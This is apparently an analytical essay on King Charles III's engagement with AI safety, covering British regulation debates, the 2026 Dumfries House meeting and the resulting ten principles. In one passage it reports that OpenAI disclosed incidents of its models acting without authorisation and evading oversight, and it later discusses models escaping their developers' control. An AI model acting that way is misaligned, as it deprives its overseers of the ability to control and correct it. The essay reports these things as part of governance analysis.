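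Britain still relied on the companies' cooperation. The AI Security Institute, which Sunak founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before release, with the developers' consent. In November the Commons business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which states that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee found ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory right for the government to examine a model, a general duty on developers to report incidents, and a government power to stop a release. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing obliges the company to act. The committee recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures, and began taking evidence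 on a global AI safety convention that Britain might pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He mainly worried that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, and officials feared that a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to American systems (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The institute's recent finding that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours shows the value of that access.

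In 2023 ministers and the King had both argued that countries should cooperate because AI crosses borders. Reynolds used the same fact as a reason for Britain not to legislate alone. His concern about access is serious, since the institute cannot test a model it does not have. But that access already depends on companies' goodwill, and they could withdraw it even without a new law. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain, wherever they build it. He and Reynolds disagree about whether developers would give up British customers to avoid a testing requirement, and the government has so far chosen not to impose one.

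## The speech given to Jensen Huang and the King's AI meetings of 2026

On 5 November 2025, two years after the AI Safety Summit, the King presented the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering at St James's Palace to seven people who had helped create modern AI. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have warned that the technology threatens humanity's existence, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. The BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers* reports that the King handed Huang a copy of the Bletchley address during the ceremony.

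Nearly everything known about the exchange comes from Huang, who described it to reporters afterwards. The Independent's *King warns of AI risks as he hands out awards* has the fuller version. Huang said the King had wanted to talk to him since a state dinner some weeks earlier, apparently the Windsor Castle banquet for President Trump that September. This time the King opened with "I need to talk to you" and gave him what Huang called a letter.

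Huang understood the message to mean that the King believed in AI's "incredible capability" but wanted to remind him that people could use it "for good and for evil", so developers should do all they can for safety. He had only just received the text and told the reporters he would read it thoroughly. His summary covers misuse but leaves out the address's prediction that models might surpass human understanding, as well as the duties to protect privacy, livelihoods and democracy. It fits the King's remark to some of the winners at the ceremony that "there's a lot of bad actors around".

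The political mood had changed since 2023. Trump was urging the industry to move fast, and earlier in 2025 the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit. Giving the head of the world's most valuable company a two-year-old speech on safety was therefore more pointed than recording it had been.

The two men met again in Washington on 28 April 2026. The King talked to Huang, Jeff Bezos, Tim Cook and other American technology leaders about the trouble university start-ups have raising money, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

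### The meeting at Dumfries House

In early September 2026, Politico reported that the King would soon gather about 30 AI figures in Scotland. A royal official told Politico that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". In The Next Web's view, the careful wording reflected the monarch's constitutional position.

The meeting took place on 17 September at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of the King's charity, The King's Foundation. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs private discussions on international affairs, organised it. Attendees included Huang, Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis and OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar. *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026) also lists representatives of Anthropic, an adviser to the Pope and the British AI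 minister, Kanishka Narayan.

They met at a tense time for the industry. Earlier that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay arguing that the industry should slow its progress. Gioino (2026) reports in *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, while Trump dismissed the idea. The day before the meeting, OpenAI had disclosed six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight.

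The King said that the substance and pace of AI's development were "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He praised what it was doing for medicine but said its creators were increasingly warning of "darker capacities – perhaps even to take life". He saw an urgent need to consider "the existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands", and asked whether "we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late". *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) quotes him telling the executives that people who value humanity and its "vital moral component" were anxiously seeking their reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls".

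"Existential" usually refers to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The King applied the word to misuse, the danger of AI "falling into the wrong hands". A machine that develops "darker capacities" is a different problem, because it could do harm even if its owner were careful. Restricting who can use a model helps against criminals and hostile states, but it does little about a model that evades the oversight of the company that built it. The King mentioned both dangers without separating them, and his phrase "sufficient means of control" could apply to either.

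This speech is hard to reconcile with the official's promise that the King would offer no views of his own. "Deeply concerning" is a view, and so is the belief that the matter is urgent. By the morning of the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) had already reported in *King Charles to tell AI leaders...* that he would urge the executives to act. The speech fits the promise better if the official meant views on policy. The King named no company or country, and the quoted passages do not mention a slowdown, the question on which his guests disagreed. He asked them to find the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI and to "build international cooperation and consensus". By the usual rule, ministers would also have written or cleared his words, and one minister was present.

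Even so, the King was closer to an ongoing dispute than he had been in 2023. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) reports that Huang, who spoke next, argued that individual companies were responsible for safety. He said they should hold back any product that was not safe enough and "keep engineering". Huang has criticised the calls to slow down, and he has a commercial interest in the question, since a slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Ten months after receiving the Bletchley address, he was still not persuaded that safety needed a coordinated slowdown. Friar, by contrast, called for joint work on safety. Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) was a few years away. None of the executives publicly committed to any changes.

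The meeting shows the use and limits of the King's convening power. He brought a leading critic of the slowdown together with companies whose chiefs had backed it, at a time when official channels were weak. The Next Web pointed out that trade disagreements had suspended a technology deal between Britain and the United States, and that Washington was asking the G20 not to build institutions for governing AI. But the King could not make his guests agree, and outsiders cannot judge how much they moved towards agreement because the Palace published his speech but not the discussion.

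### The ten principles

The discussions continued for another eleven weeks. On 4 December the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for those who had taken part, and the Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended, four days after warning that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which its capabilities might outrun human control. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, paraphrases the principles, which amount to the following:

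- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- It must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense.
- Those who hold power over the technology should have to answer for it.
- Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
- The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
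- AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
- It can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

Few people would reject any of these. The first is the most debatable, because calling AI "essential" to progress assumes that companies should keep building it. The third would matter most in a dispute over a dangerous model, but Constantin's summary includes no test for when caution requires a developer to stop.

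Reporters described the fifth principle in different ways. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes it as humans retaining responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), from the Associated Press, describes it as humans always being in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". The second version is much more demanding, because a company that cannot stop a system can still accept responsibility for it but does not control it. The Ditchley Foundation's own summary uses the phrase "human accountability", which favours the weaker reading.

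The principles go further than the Bletchley Declaration by including "potential existential risks" among the unintended consequences that developers should address. The declaration does not use the word "existential". But neither Constantin's list nor the foundation's summary mentions privacy or democracy, which the King asked leaders to protect in 2023.

According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), participants in the September meeting considered whether they could collectively champion a set of principles. The wording then "evolved through further confidential discussions" that the foundation ran. Companies, government, universities, civil society and philanthropy contributed. Confidentiality may have helped competitors talk freely, but it also means that the public cannot learn who asked for stronger language or who resisted it.

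The principles are meant to describe values and limits that companies and governments can use to judge their choices. The foundation says they do not prescribe a regulatory system and cannot settle every philosophical question, such as what form AI will ultimately take or how people will see themselves once they are no longer the only source of advanced intelligence.

### What the companies agreed to

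Some headlines gave the King and the companies a larger role than the Ditchley Foundation's announcement does. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026) presented the King as leading a campaign, and The Straits Times's headline said he set out the principles with "tech giants". The Straits Times story itself says the guidelines were "developed with" Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The foundation calls the company representatives "participants" and says that those at the reception had contributed to the principles. It lists no signatories and does not report that any company promised to follow them.

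The companies took part in the drafting, and some of their senior people then praised the result. OpenAI came closest to an endorsement. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs its work with governments, said "we welcome" the principles and thanked the King for his leadership. He added that developers have a duty to let safety set "the pace of progress" and to keep people "always in control". This duty goes further than the accountability principle as the foundation summarises it. Taken literally, it would require OpenAI to wait whenever its safety work fell behind, but Osborne did not say who would decide when that had happened.

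Hassabis called the principles an important contribution to the global debate. He also said that AI carried "real and serious risks", that the time left to get the science right was shrinking, and that safety and security research needed about ten times the resources and talent it had. The tenfold figure is more specific than anything in the summaries of the principles, and outsiders could check it against a company's budget.

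John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice. He said they would need to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, keep testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and be able to step in when something goes wrong. The principles leave much of this open, and "safe by design" means little until someone has chosen the tests and decided what happens to a model that fails them.

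The most obvious objection to the principles is that they bind no one. A company can praise them and then release an inadequately tested model without breaking any promise. The companies under the most commercial pressure have the strongest reasons to do so, and the principles do not change those reasons.

Hassabis has in effect replied, saying he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by, their relationship with technology and how countries can work together. Legislators need some idea of what they want to protect, and a law against a particular practice cannot supply it. In July he had called for a global standards organisation for AI, based in the United States, so his answer does not amount to opposing rules. Shared principles might help prepare for such a body, and in the meantime journalists and employees can quote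 them back at a company.

This is a good defence of having principles, but it does little to show that principles are enough. The slowdown dispute was partly about competition, and a developer that agrees with all ten principles may still fear losing customers to a rival that ignores them. Two days after the reception, the British government ruled out a frontier AI law. Burnham hopes instead for a global agreement that leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027, though American resistance to G20 institutions makes this difficult. The King seemed to recognise the problem at the reception, where he hoped for "the more rapid and practical implementation of these principles" and said there was "little time to lose".

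James Arroyo, the Ditchley Foundation's director, said that the gathering would not have been possible without the King's "unique convening power". Arroyo had reason to praise the King because his organisation ran the talks, but an outside observer made a similar point. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that there was "a certain sort of cachet" in going to Buckingham Palace. He also said that Britain has a voice in AI, although the United States and China lead the field.

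A drawback of that position is that the companies and governments with most control over frontier AI are elsewhere. The reports of the September and December meetings name no Chinese company, although Alibaba and Tencent had both attended the summit at Bletchley Park. The Ditchley Foundation had also included Chinese participants in a discussion it held with Berkeley to prepare for that summit. American developers who worry about Chinese rivals will not be much reassured by principles that those rivals did not help to write.

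### How the King's words changed

The Bletchley address opened a meeting of governments at which companies were guests, and the King did not specify who "those with responsibility" were. At Dumfries House he spoke to people who build and sell AI and asked for "your reassurance". He told them their task was "not merely to advance technology" but to keep it in the service of humanity, community and the natural world. This was more direct and suited an audience that could act without waiting for a treaty, though a company can give reassurance without changing its product.

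His warning had become much stronger. In 2023 he spoke of "significant risks" and attributed the prediction that AI might surpass human understanding to unnamed others. He used "existential threats" only for climate change and the loss of species. By September 2026 he was speaking of existential dangers from AI and its possible capacity to kill. One report of the Bletchley address had wrongly suggested that he wanted action on AI "before it is too late", but at Dumfries House he said almost exactly that. He made this call for urgency himself, though he still attributed the worst possibility to others, who were now the technology's own creators.

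The change does not prove that his private opinion had shifted. Ministers may have been willing to approve stronger language in 2026, when Burnham was giving similar warnings and AI insiders were publicly discussing extinction. The evidence had also changed, because companies were reporting behaviour by their own models that had been mostly a prediction in 2023.

The Bletchley address presented the international effort on climate change as a model for cooperation, while the quoted passages from 2026 refer instead to "harmony", the philosophy of nature's limits that he had set out in his 2010 book. At Dumfries House he said it was relevant to AI because innovation belongs within "the wider systems upon which we all depend". At the Palace he said that technological progress and human values "are not opposing forces" and could develop in harmony. His charity shares this emphasis. *The Dumfries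 House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) calls the framework "environmentally conscious" and recommends drawing on the wisdom of the natural world.

Harmony has some advantages over the climate analogy. A single company can apply it, for example by asking how much water and electricity a data centre will take from people living nearby. It also doesn't rely on the example of an international effort that the King himself considered badly off track. However, harmony lacks institutions to copy, such as the scientific panel and treaty of the climate effort. Harmony also gives little guidance when progress and human values conflict, as they would if a model that could speed up medical research also helped someone make a weapon.
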